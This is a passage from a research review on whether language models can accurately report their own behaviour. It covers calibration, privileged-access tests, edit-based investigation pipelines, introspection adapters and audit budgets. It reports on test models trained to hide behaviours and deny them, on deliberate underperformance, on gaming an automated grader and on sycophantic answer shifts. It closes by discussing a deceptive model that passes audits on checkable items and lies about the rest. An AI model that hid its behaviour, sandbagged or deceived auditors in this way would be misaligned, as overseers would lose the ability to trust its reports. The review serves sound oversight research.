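On held-out topics, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. Some of this improvement may come from a change of method, since the first figure comes from asking untrained models for a percentage and the second from the probe. When Qwen3.5-9B trained on medical questions and then saw new medical topics, its confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was far too confident on many questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option.

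Arithmetic gave the reverse result. The held-out problems were easy multiplications that closely resembled the training problems, and the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But on science or medicine questions, the confidence of models trained on arithmetic followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the datasets, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more confidence tended to follow consistency.

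The two abilities also appeared at different times. In this part of the study, Yax and colleagues trained on the medical questions for eight passes instead of one to see what happened late in training. The correlation between confidence and consistency peaked early and then held steady. On the science and medical training questions, confidence later followed accuracy almost perfectly, but on the held-out topics it kept following consistency.

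The timing resembles training on noisy labels, where models learn a general pattern first and individual labels later, except that here the individual labels were true. It is also consistent with shared computation, because the general pattern was a property of the model's own answers. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine, so the signal was not just a copy of the final probabilities. The advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost vanished.

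These models used rank-8 adapters, as Atkinson and colleagues did, and a learning rate of 0.00005. Their tasks were very different from the hint task, but their success makes the learning rate a more plausible explanation than the rank for why low-rank adapters failed on Qwen3-8B.

In the experiments on hints, moving toward the current behavior corrected false labels because the true labels described that behavior. Whether an answer is right also depends on facts outside the model. In the table's second row, the probability that the answer is right is 0.01, but a report that follows consistency would be near 0.88. Qwen3.5-9B never estimated its accuracy on the new medical topics at below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its true accuracy was lower on many questions.

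Consistency is still a useful sign of correctness, because a capable model that always gives the same answer is often right. But it doesn't flag confident mistakes, where a warning would help most. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors from the inside, because its false beliefs can be as firm as its true ones. In their science and medical runs, longer training taught the models which training questions they got wrong, but not how to recognize confident mistakes on new topics.

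## Does a model know more about itself than an outsider can learn?

If a model's reports reuse the computation behind its answers, the model draws on something no other model has. Philosophers call the special way people know their own mental states privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behavior, while everyone else has to infer it. Researchers look for a similar advantage in language models by testing whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model trained on the same data about that behavior.

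A correct self-report can rest on evidence that anyone could read, so the second model is needed for comparison. In a case the paper recounts, Comsa and Shanahan found that a language model could correctly state the temperature at which it had written a sentence. Song and colleagues then showed that its answer depended on the sentence's style. When they asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model usually reported a high temperature whatever the real setting. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence guessed the temperature just as well.

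### One reporter or two

Introspective coupling differs from privileged access. The Self and Orig scores compare one model's reports with two sets of behavior, while a test of privileged access compares two models' reports with one set of behavior. Either result can occur without the other, as these invented scores show.

| | Model's reports, graded on its current behavior (Self) | Model's reports, graded on the original behavior (Orig) | Outsider's reports, graded on the model's current behavior |
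|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling without privileged access | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Privileged access without coupling | 80% | 85% | 60% |

In the first row, the model's reports have kept up with its behavior, but an outsider describes that behavior equally well. In the second row, the reports lag behind the behavior but are still far better than the outsider's.

Guo and colleagues suggest that coupling is a "different but potentially stronger version of privileged access", because their model described changes that were not in its labels. Coupling is different, but showing that it is stronger would require a comparison with an outsider trained on labels made from the changed behavior. The fresh copy of Qwen had such labels, but it was not fully an outsider because it was partly describing itself.

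### Predicting the second letter

The standard form of the two-reporter test comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model on 30,000 examples to predict a property of the answer it would give to a prompt, such as the answer's second character or whether the answer would be an even number. A model that would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should reply "u" when asked for the second character. They then trained a second model to predict the same properties of the first model's answers, using the same number and mix of examples. Neither model could write out its reasoning before replying, and the test used kinds of prompts that were not in the training data.

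Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the advantage. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples of Llama's behavior, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain it either. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

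With training, Llama's predictions also came to reflect how probable its other answers were, even though each label recorded only its most likely answer. On a task about lists of animals, training reduced the average error in these probabilities from 23 points to 8.7. Training on another model's behavior reduced it only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other tasks.

Binder and colleagues also changed the behavior of a GPT-4o model that had already learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about its own behavior. On new prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time, the old behavior 21.7% of the time, and neither 43% of the time. Guo and colleagues reported a similar result almost two years later, and both have the same gap as evidence of privileged access. Binder and colleagues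 argued that another model would be unlikely to guess how the behavior had shifted, but they did not train one to try.

The advantage did not extend to longer responses. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked to predict the sentiment of a film review or the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suspected that the models were simulating their answers internally, which is feasible for a word but not for a whole review.

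More importantly for the hint task, they found that a model had no advantage over another model in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway it. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so both had learned a good deal about when Llama gives in.

### Three kinds of explanation

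Li and colleagues found an advantage on the hint task and on two tasks about a model's internal workings. The first involved features, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to a particular kind of text, such as the names of cities. The researchers inserted a feature from Llama-3.1-8B into the input of the model being tested, where a word would go, and trained that model to describe what the feature responds to. The second task was to predict how copying an activation from one run into another would change the model's answer.

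| Task | Model described | Score when describing itself | Score of the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of copying an activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Effect of copying an activation | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Effect of removing the hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Effect of removing the hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

In describing its own features, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for how closely its descriptions matched the reference descriptions. Qwen scored 70.3 on the same features, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored only 63.9, so size didn't make up for being an outsider. But the older Llama-3-8B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B scored about 77, as high as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The best predictor of a good score was how similar a model's activations were to those of the model it described. Privileged access is therefore a matter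 of degree, and a closely related model can have as much of it as the model itself.

The researchers also raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score to 74.1 by first training a simple conversion between the two models' activations. Much of its disadvantage had come from receiving the features in an unfamiliar format. *Can LLMs Introspect?* objects to the whole approach because every model computes in its own format, so an advantage in reading that format follows from the architecture and isn't evidence of introspection.

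The objection is strong for features but weaker for the other tasks. In the hint task, both models read ordinary text. In the copying task, Qwen scored 59.9% even without the activation in its input, while Llama scored 54.1% with it. Most of Qwen's lead in that task must therefore have come from something other than reading the activation.

Self-description also needed fewer examples. With 1,024 features per layer, 0.8% of the full training set, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores on four measures. Qwen reached between 24% and 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's. A developer with few labeled examples would therefore gain the most from having the model describe its own features. Li and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on the hint task.

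### Explanations that help a reader predict

Models may also reveal something about themselves in the free-form explanations they give without special training. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, drawn from data on patients, employees and moral dilemmas. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses the first model's verdict on a patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

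NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right on 70 of 100 cases without the explanation and on 79 with it, the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, is 9/30 = 30%. The models scored between 11% and 37%.

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had reached the same verdict. The models' own explanations helped predictors more in all five families, by between 1.7 points of NSG for Google's Gemma 3 and 4.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The effect is impressively consistent but small. Without an explanation, predictors were wrong in roughly 30% of cases, so three points of NSG amount to about one more correct prediction per hundred.

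The outsider was also at a disadvantage because it saw one case and one verdict and wasn't trained on the other model's past behavior. Some of the model's advantage may come from private reasoning it writes before it answers, although the Gemma models don't write any.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and about 6% to 9% for the leading ones. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, though a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it wouldn't. Some of these failures occur because models answer inconsistently, but the explanations would still mislead a supervisor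 who relied on them.

### When the outsider does as well

Karvonen and colleagues ran the two-reporter test on their edited prompts and found that neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 23,944 examples about Qwen, and trained both again on the same number about Llama. Each example showed a conversation, proposed an edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change a particular behavior. On about 1,400 to 1,500 held-out questions per model, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

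Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took the same test with no training on either model, and the four trained models only approached or matched it. General knowledge of how language models behave was enough to predict about as well as a model trained on 24,000 examples of its own behavior. In a separate run, the researchers added a behavior penalty that kept Qwen's ordinary responses almost unchanged. Its predictions did not improve, so drift in its behavior probably wasn't limiting them.

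Blandfort and Pawar found that an outsider can predict a model's behavior better than the model itself can. They gave untrained models a record of their own measured behavior and asked them to predict their scores on new tests. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the results. When Claude Sonnet 4 read the same records, its predictions had a correlation of 0.28. The models were also no better at using their own record than at using another model's.

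Other apparent cases of self-knowledge disappear under closer testing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* sets two conditions for a valid test. It must be impossible to give the right answer from the input alone, and the report must come from a representation of the model's own state, not just from the ordinary processing that the state is part of.

The researchers applied the first condition to a study in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. The labels recorded how strongly a model's internal layers favored a fact it had learned (Paris is the capital of France) when the prompt claimed something else (Rome). The researchers trained a simple classifier using only the vectors for two names, such as France and Rome, before the model had processed them. It predicted the labels more accurately than the models did. The classifier was right 50% of the time for Llama 3 70B and 57%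 for Gemma 3 27B, while the models scored 46% and 48% on themselves.

For the second condition, the researchers turned to experiments that add a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B sometimes did, but they also reported tampering when their activations were left alone and the prompt told them they were obsessed with the concept. Neither model reliably told the two kinds of interference apart when given a separate option for each. The models may therefore detect only that something is unusual.

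A model that answers the hint question by simulating its own reply would meet the first condition and fail the second. This hardly matters to a supervisor, because a correct answer is equally useful whether the model simulated or introspected. The first condition matters more, because there is no need to ask the model for information that anyone can get from the prompt. Li and colleagues tested this condition in the hint task by comparing each model with a single outsider, and a stronger outsider might have closed the gap.

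### The same two models, opposite results

The most direct conflict is between the results of Li and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues, who used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the tests below. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. This conclusion is consistent with both results but does not explain them.

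| | Li and colleagues, hint task | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | about 12,600 | 23,944 |
| What the edit changes | always removes a hint | almost anything in the prompt |
| The model's ordinary answer | one letter | usually free text |
| Whether the reporter sees that answer | no | yes |
| What the report must state | whether the answer changes, and the letter without the hint | yes or no |
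| Advantage in predicting itself | 25 points for Qwen, 7 for Llama | none for either |

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure what explains the difference and offer two possibilities. Privileged access may be fragile, as the null result on hints in the earlier study by Binder and colleagues suggests. Or a broad range of questions may need more data, because a reporter can benefit from private information only after learning how the model behaves in general, which any model can learn. The general pattern is quick to learn when every question is about a hint, but 24,000 examples may not be enough for edits of every kind.

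Li and colleagues' data-efficiency result is some evidence against the second possibility. Llama already had a large lead in describing its own features with few examples, and that lead did not depend on first learning a general pattern. But features are a very different subject, so this isn't decisive. Plotting both reporters' accuracy on the varied edits against the number of examples would show whether a gap develops.

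The question format may explain more. In the hint task, neither reporter sees the model's answer. Qwen can work out what it would choose with or without the hint, but Llama has to learn how Qwen would answer thousands of exam questions. Karvonen and colleagues show the reporter the model's full response, so the outsider starts with much of the information that only the model would otherwise have.

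Naming the letter also favors the model being described, because Llama and Qwen will often answer the same question differently. The outsiders scored 58.1% and 56.7%, only slightly above 53%, the share of hint questions on which Guo and colleagues found that the two models' labels agreed. An outsider that described itself would therefore do almost as well, so the outsiders may have learned very little about the other model. This comparison is rough because the hints were worded differently.

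Llama's lead over Qwen in describing Llama shrank to about three F1 points on the narrower question of whether the answer would change. Qwen still led by 16.5 points in describing itself, so knowing the letter doesn't fully explain the advantage. But knowing it also helps on this question, as it did on the Jabberwocky questions, because the model can compare it with the hinted letter. Binder and colleagues found no advantage on a test that apparently asked only whether the model would give in, which is consistent with this explanation.

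Long responses are another obstacle, because a model would have to simulate the whole response before answering "yes" or "no" about how an edit would change it. If privileged access depends on simulation, that access should disappear on such questions, as it did for film reviews.

The training method is a less likely cause. Binder and colleagues found a large advantage in a Llama model trained with adapters, and Li and colleagues found that models trained with adapters described features as well as fully fine-tuned models did. Adapter rank could still matter, because Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen with adapters of rank 64, and Guo and colleagues found no coupling at rank 80 or below.

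### Questions on which the models differ

The way researchers calculate the score can also hide an advantage. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's activations contain private information about whether its answer will be correct. They trained simple classifiers to predict one model's correctness, either from its own activations or from another model's activations on the same question. Over all the questions, the two kinds of classifier did about equally well in most comparisons.

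The three tested models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. A classifier using Llama's activations could therefore predict Qwen's success fairly well by detecting whether Llama would succeed. The researchers then scored the same classifiers, without retraining them, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now gave an advantage of about 5% in every comparison on factual questions, but still gave none on mathematics.

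Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the factual advantage comes from memory, because models differ in which facts they can retrieve. The advantage grew in later layers, as expected if retrieval builds up through the network. Their classifiers read activations directly, so the result doesn't show that the models could express this information in words. The result does fit the hint task, which asks about exam questions that depend heavily on the facts each model has learned.

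Researchers could apply the same analysis to the varied edits. If most edits affect Qwen and Llama alike, each model can predict the other by predicting itself, so a tie over all the questions is weak evidence about private information. Researchers could run both models on the same edits and compare the reporters only where the measured effects differ. If Qwen still did no better than Llama at predicting Qwen, the case against privileged access on this kind of question would be much stronger.

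### Choosing between a report and an outside prediction

Self-reports can be useful to a supervisor even if the model has no privileged access to its own behavior and a well-trained outsider could eventually describe it just as well. If the reports are coupled to the behavior, they can reveal changes in it without new labels, while an outsider would need new examples to learn about those changes.

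A supervisor has less reason to prefer a model's own account if an outsider can do as well. Training an outsider doesn't change the supervised model's behavior, and the supervisor can keep the outsider fixed while the model changes. When the edits are varied, a strong general model may need no training on the supervised model. A model's own report has the clearest advantage when its answers are short, depend on what it happens to know, and are hidden from the outsider.

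Those cases are also the easiest to check by running the model twice. Supervisors would most want self-reports where they can't run that check, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. Researchers have no verified answers to such questions, so they can't yet measure whether the model or the outsider would be right more often.

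## What to pay for when supervising self-reports

The best way to spend a budget for supervising self-reports depends mostly on the price of a label. A label for the hint question takes two short runs of the model and a few lines of code. Karvonen and colleagues paid a dollar or two per investigation for labels about behavior that nobody planted. A label for a hidden trait can require training a new model to have that trait.

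A sensible first step is to try a strong outside model such as Claude Opus 4.8, which needs no labels and did about as well on varied edits as models trained to predict their own behavior. Self-report training is worth paying for only if it offers more than the outside model does.

### Label once and hold the behavior in place

On the hint task, labels made once from the original model were enough as long as training included a behavior penalty, even one with a very small weight. Computing the penalty requires only ordinary prompts and the original model's probabilities, so it costs much less than relabeling when labels are expensive.

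In a preliminary run on Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues applied the penalty to only 1% of the training samples, using ordinary chat data. On held-out conversations, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.03, roughly the change from storing a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16. Qwen also kept its ability to reason in writing before answering, which training without the penalty had damaged, but its predictions about itself did not improve.

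A developer should therefore use the penalty to protect the product and keep the labels true, but should not expect it to make reports more accurate on questions like these. Karvonen and colleagues suggest adding self-report training after all other training, so that the labels describe the model users will get. However, adapters as narrow as theirs did not produce coupling on the hint task, so it would be risky to assume that the reports would follow any remaining drift.

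Sometimes a developer can't keep a model's behavior fixed because the model is still being trained for other purposes. In experiments that mixed self-report training with ordinary data, Guo and colleagues found that the reports tracked the changes in behavior even though the labels stayed fixed. This is a reason to keep the old labels during such training and pay for an audit afterward. If the reports fail the audit, the next expense is new labels. Where a label takes only two short runs, refreshing the whole set occasionally is an inexpensive precaution.

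### Borrow the edits and measure the outcomes again

Training Qwen on Llama's labels lowered Qwen's Self score by 19 points. For hint questions, that loss isn't worth it, because using Llama's labels saves only two short runs per label.

For expensive labels, most of the money goes into finding a prompt edit worth testing, and that edit can be tried on any model. A developer could take the edits from someone else's investigations, run their own model on the original and edited prompts, and get labels that are true of their own model. The same method could update stale labels without paying for the search again. But the investigator picked edits that affected the first model, so more of them may have no effect on the second, and behaviors peculiar to the second model will be missing. No published experiment appears to have measured how much is lost by reusing edits this way.

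### Paying an investigator to find behavior

Karvonen and colleagues call their pipeline CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. In one of its cases, Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and in its written reasoning it cited the show's popularity. When the show was last on the list, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

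The pipeline has four steps:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 10 or 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from real conversations.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, flags an unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behavior in a single response.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and reruns the model on each version. A separate model answers the detection question for every new response.
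4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers keep only the cases with high scores.

Each investigation yields up to four labels. Up to two describe edits that changed the behavior, and up to two describe edits that looked promising but had little effect.

| | Cases for evaluation | Cases for training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to each version of a prompt | 30 | 10 |
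| Judge scores per case | 5 | 1 |
| Step 2, flagging the behavior | $0.20 | $0.08 |
| Step 3, testing prompt edits | $0.96 | $0.70 |
| Step 4, judging the explanation | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Whole case | about $1.90 | about $0.90 |

These figures cover fees for Opus but not the cost of running the model under study. About 22,000 of the training investigations produced 36,824 yes-or-no labels, at roughly 55 cents per label. Using one judge score instead of five would cut the cost of an evaluation case from $1.90 to about $1.30, and Karvonen and colleagues think one is probably enough.

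A cheaper investigator saves much more. Karvonen and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of what Opus cost. They give no dollar figure because they hosted the model themselves, and the price depends on the hosting. Labels from a weaker investigator are just as accurate, since each comes from rerunning the model being investigated, but a weaker investigator may find duller behaviors and test fewer possible causes.

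### What those labels bought

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Opus's investigations and Qwen3.5-397B on its own investigations. They then asked both models about hints, which the training had not targeted. In one test, users gave their own opinion of a Reddit story. In the other, exam questions came with hints such as a professor's supposed answer. Each test had 150 cases in which the hint had changed the answer and 150 in which it had made little difference.

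| | Opinion changed the answer: reported | Opinion didn't: falsely reported | Exam cue changed the answer: reported | Exam cue didn't: falsely reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8 judging Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
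| Opus 4.8 judging Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the small model answered yes to nearly every question and the large one answered no. Training on varied edits helped both, so it did transfer to a kind of question they had not practiced. But the large model still missed 89% of the cases in which a user's opinion had swayed it. Its probabilities separated the cases better than its yes-or-no answers did, so a lower threshold for "yes" might recover some of them, though setting that threshold would require separate labeled examples.

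The researchers also tested the models on new investigations, including some based on conversations from PETRI, an automated tool that puts models through risky scenarios. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Both trained models came within 0.03 of Opus on every set. When the researchers restored the cases their quality filters had removed, the trained models beat Opus by 0.015 and 0.033. The gain came mainly from behaviors with vague causes, such as a habit of choosing a particular name in certain kinds of stories.

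Training on open-ended explanations was less worthwhile. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same models to answer "why" questions with a full account of the causes, then checked whether the models named the cue as a cause when it had mattered and left it out when it hadn't. The large model improved from 59% to 68%, slightly above Opus at 64%. The small model didn't improve. Before training, it almost never mentioned the user's opinion. Afterward, it named that opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where it had mattered and 82% of the cases where it hadn't.

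On new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but made strong models' predictions less accurate. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. Until they are more reliable, a limited budget should go to yes-or-no labels, which a developer can also check one by one.

Karvonen and colleagues found that three tools for reading a model's activations did not help Opus 4.8 predict how edits would affect Gemma-3-27B. Its AUROC was 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with one of the tools. The tools usually picked up both the edited detail and the behavior, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

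### Making the behavior so that the label comes free

Another way to get a label is to choose the behavior first and train it into a model. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with hundreds of versions of Llama-3.3-70B in *Introspection Adapters*. One version played down fire risks, another mentioned tidal pools in any context, and a third added errors when asked to fix spelling. The researchers knew what each version had learned, so they could write its label without investigating the model.

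They then trained a single adapter across all these versions. At each step, they attached it to some of the versions and trained it to make each one describe its own behavior. In a second stage, they used pairs of reports, one accurate and one wrong, to make accurate ones more likely. The adapter can then be attached to any new version of the same base model, including versions whose behavior nobody knows. These reports describe general habits, whereas hint reports describe how one cue affected one answer.

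The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors, such as covert political loyalties, and not to confess them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best tool that reads activations. The adapter drew at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models. On a model with 52 trained habits that all served the hidden goal of scoring well with an automated grader, the adapter brought out 16 of the habits but never the goal.

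The adapter's main weakness is false reports, each of which requires a follow-up check. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses about two models that underperform on tests on purpose. Its false-report rate was 15.8% on AuditBench models, which don't do this. On the unaltered base model, many of the reports described behaviors from the adapter's training set that the model didn't have.

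The adapter also reports a behavior less often when that behavior was in the base model from the start. The rate was 8% to 10% of responses, compared with 22% to 26% when Shenoy and colleagues added the behavior after training the adapter.

A label can be wrong even here, because training may fail to implant the habit. Some models in the category of rare habits never showed the habit they were supposed to have. Shenoy and colleagues trained three adapters on Qwen3-14B with these models and three without them, and found no clear difference. This suggests some tolerance for false labels, but the evidence is weak because a model can learn a habit from its training examples without showing it in a test, which would make the label partly true.

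Almost all the cost comes at the beginning, because the full collection has 682 altered models, while applying the finished adapter takes little more than asking questions. This expense makes sense for a company that must inspect many fine-tuned versions of one model, such as those its customers create. For a single model, measured edits would be a better use of the money.

### Auditing the reports

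A developer should budget for an audit first, because it costs very little compared with the labels. The auditor builds the old and current answer keys for prompts that the model did not see in training, rerunning the current model with and without the cue. The auditor then keeps only the prompts on which the keys differ, asks the current model for its report on each, and counts how many reports match each key.

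Suppose an auditor tries 140 new hint questions and the two keys differ on 21 of them. Of the 21 reports, 17 match the current behavior and 4 match the old label. If reports were equally likely to match either key, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The audit takes 560 short runs and 21 reports, while the training labels for the hint task took about 25,000 runs.

The number of disagreements needed depends on how strongly the reports lean toward the current behavior. If a share p of them match it, then

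n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

gives an 80% chance of telling p from an even split. The table uses the shares that Guo and colleagues measured on hints (79%) and refusals (63%).

| Share matching current behavior | Disagreements needed | Prompts to audit if 15% differ | Prompts to audit if 5% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 21 | 140 | 420 |
| 63% | 114 | 760 | 2,280 |

The formula assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level and uses a normal approximation, which slightly underestimates the sample needed when samples are small. An exact test needs 23 disagreements for the 79% case, or about 153 prompts, and the reports pass if at least 17 of the 23 match the current behavior. The prompts must also be independent, so ten rewordings of one question don't count as ten prompts.

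Because fifteen percent is an average, 140 prompts will contain fewer than 21 disagreements about half the time. The auditor can keep adding prompts until there are enough. This doesn't bias the result as long as the decision to stop depends on the two answer keys and not on the reports.

The formula also assumes that every report matches one of the two keys, but a hint report can name a letter that matches neither. The auditor should exclude those reports from the test but publish how many there were, because they are wrong under either key.

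The formula also assumes that the keys are correct, but with free-form answers some disagreements may be sampling noise. If a third of them were noise, a true share of 79% would look like 69%, and the audit would need about 50 disagreements instead of 21. Running each prompt several times may therefore be a better use of money for refusals than adding prompts.

A stronger penalty makes this audit larger, as the last column shows, but also less important. If the behavior changed on only 5% of questions, outdated descriptions can make at most 5% of the reports wrong.

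Passing the audit means reports lean toward the current behavior, but they could still be wrong too often to be useful. The auditor should therefore also compute the Self score on all the prompts, separately for those where the cue mattered and those where it didn't.

A test set costs more for the varied edits in CHIVE. One evaluation run on Qwen3-8B produced 1,497 claims after filtering, and such a run costs about $3,300, or $2.20 per claim. An audit of 760 claims would cost about $1,700 the first time. Later audits could reuse the edits, so the only costs would be for new responses and the model that classifies them.

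### Failures to look for

A model learns nothing from this method if its behavior rarely varies. If a cue changes the answer on 2% of prompts, a model that always reports "no change" is right 98% of the time, and a set of 10,000 labels has only 200 examples of a change. Guo and colleagues ran into this problem with refusals. Trying the cue on a few hundred prompts and counting the correct replies is an easy way to spot the problem before training. After training, it appears as a high overall score with almost no correct reports of the rarer reply.

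A stronger cue or a balanced selection of prompts can fix the training set, but balance has a drawback when influence is rare in real use. The trained Qwen3-8B caught 82% of the cases in which a user's opinion changed its answer and falsely reported influence in 9% of the others. That is a good result on a balanced test, but if opinions changed only 2% of its answers in real use, about five in six of its reports of influence would be false.

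A consistent mistake by the labeler, such as always denying influence, is harder to find, because new labels from the same labeler will contain it too. The best check is to rerun the model with the cue removed and sort the errors by topic and prompt length. Karvonen and colleagues also hid the outcome of each edit from the model that described it, so that its wording could not reveal whether the edit had worked.

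Good results on hints may not extend to other questions. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trained the reasoning that models write before they answer. A second model read this reasoning and tried to predict what the first would answer if the question were changed. Reasoning that led to a correct prediction became a training example, and the model rewrote the rest to admit the hint's influence. After training, gpt-oss-120b went against its own first opinion when judging a husband and wife's quarrel over a donut, and wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

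With planted cues, the second model's predictions improved by about 35 points. With general questions, such as a related question about different things, they improved by 2 points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable. The 2 points are plain accuracy, while the score for cues combines the share of influenced answers caught (TPR) with the share of false alarms (FPR):

G-mean = √(TPR × (1 − FPR))

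Even so, the contrast is large, and on two of the four datasets the gain on general questions came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning. Within the hint task, Qwen3-235B's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues that argued for an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against one.

Hase and Potts saw no transfer between cues and general questions, but Karvonen and colleagues saw transfer in one direction, from varied edits to hints. A developer who wants reports on many kinds of behavior should therefore spend on variety in the labels before quantity, and keep at least one kind of question out of training as a test. Success on hints is cheap. A small run by Hase and Potts raised the score from 47% to 82% in two and a half hours, for about $6.25.

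These experiments hardly test the failure that matters most for safety, which is a model with a reason to mislead. AuditBench comes closest. Researchers had trained its models to deny their behavior, and the adapter still got many of them to describe it. But the denial was a trained habit. The models were not pursuing a goal of their own that an honest report would threaten, and nothing suggests they tried to resist the adapter's training.

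Guo and colleagues leave open whether self-reports would stay faithful in a model that had learned to deceive. An audit can't settle this, because it covers only items that somebody can check by rerunning the model, and a deceptive model could answer those truthfully and lie about the rest. More labels of the same kind would not expose the deception, so money set aside for this risk should go to methods that don't rely on the model's self-reports.
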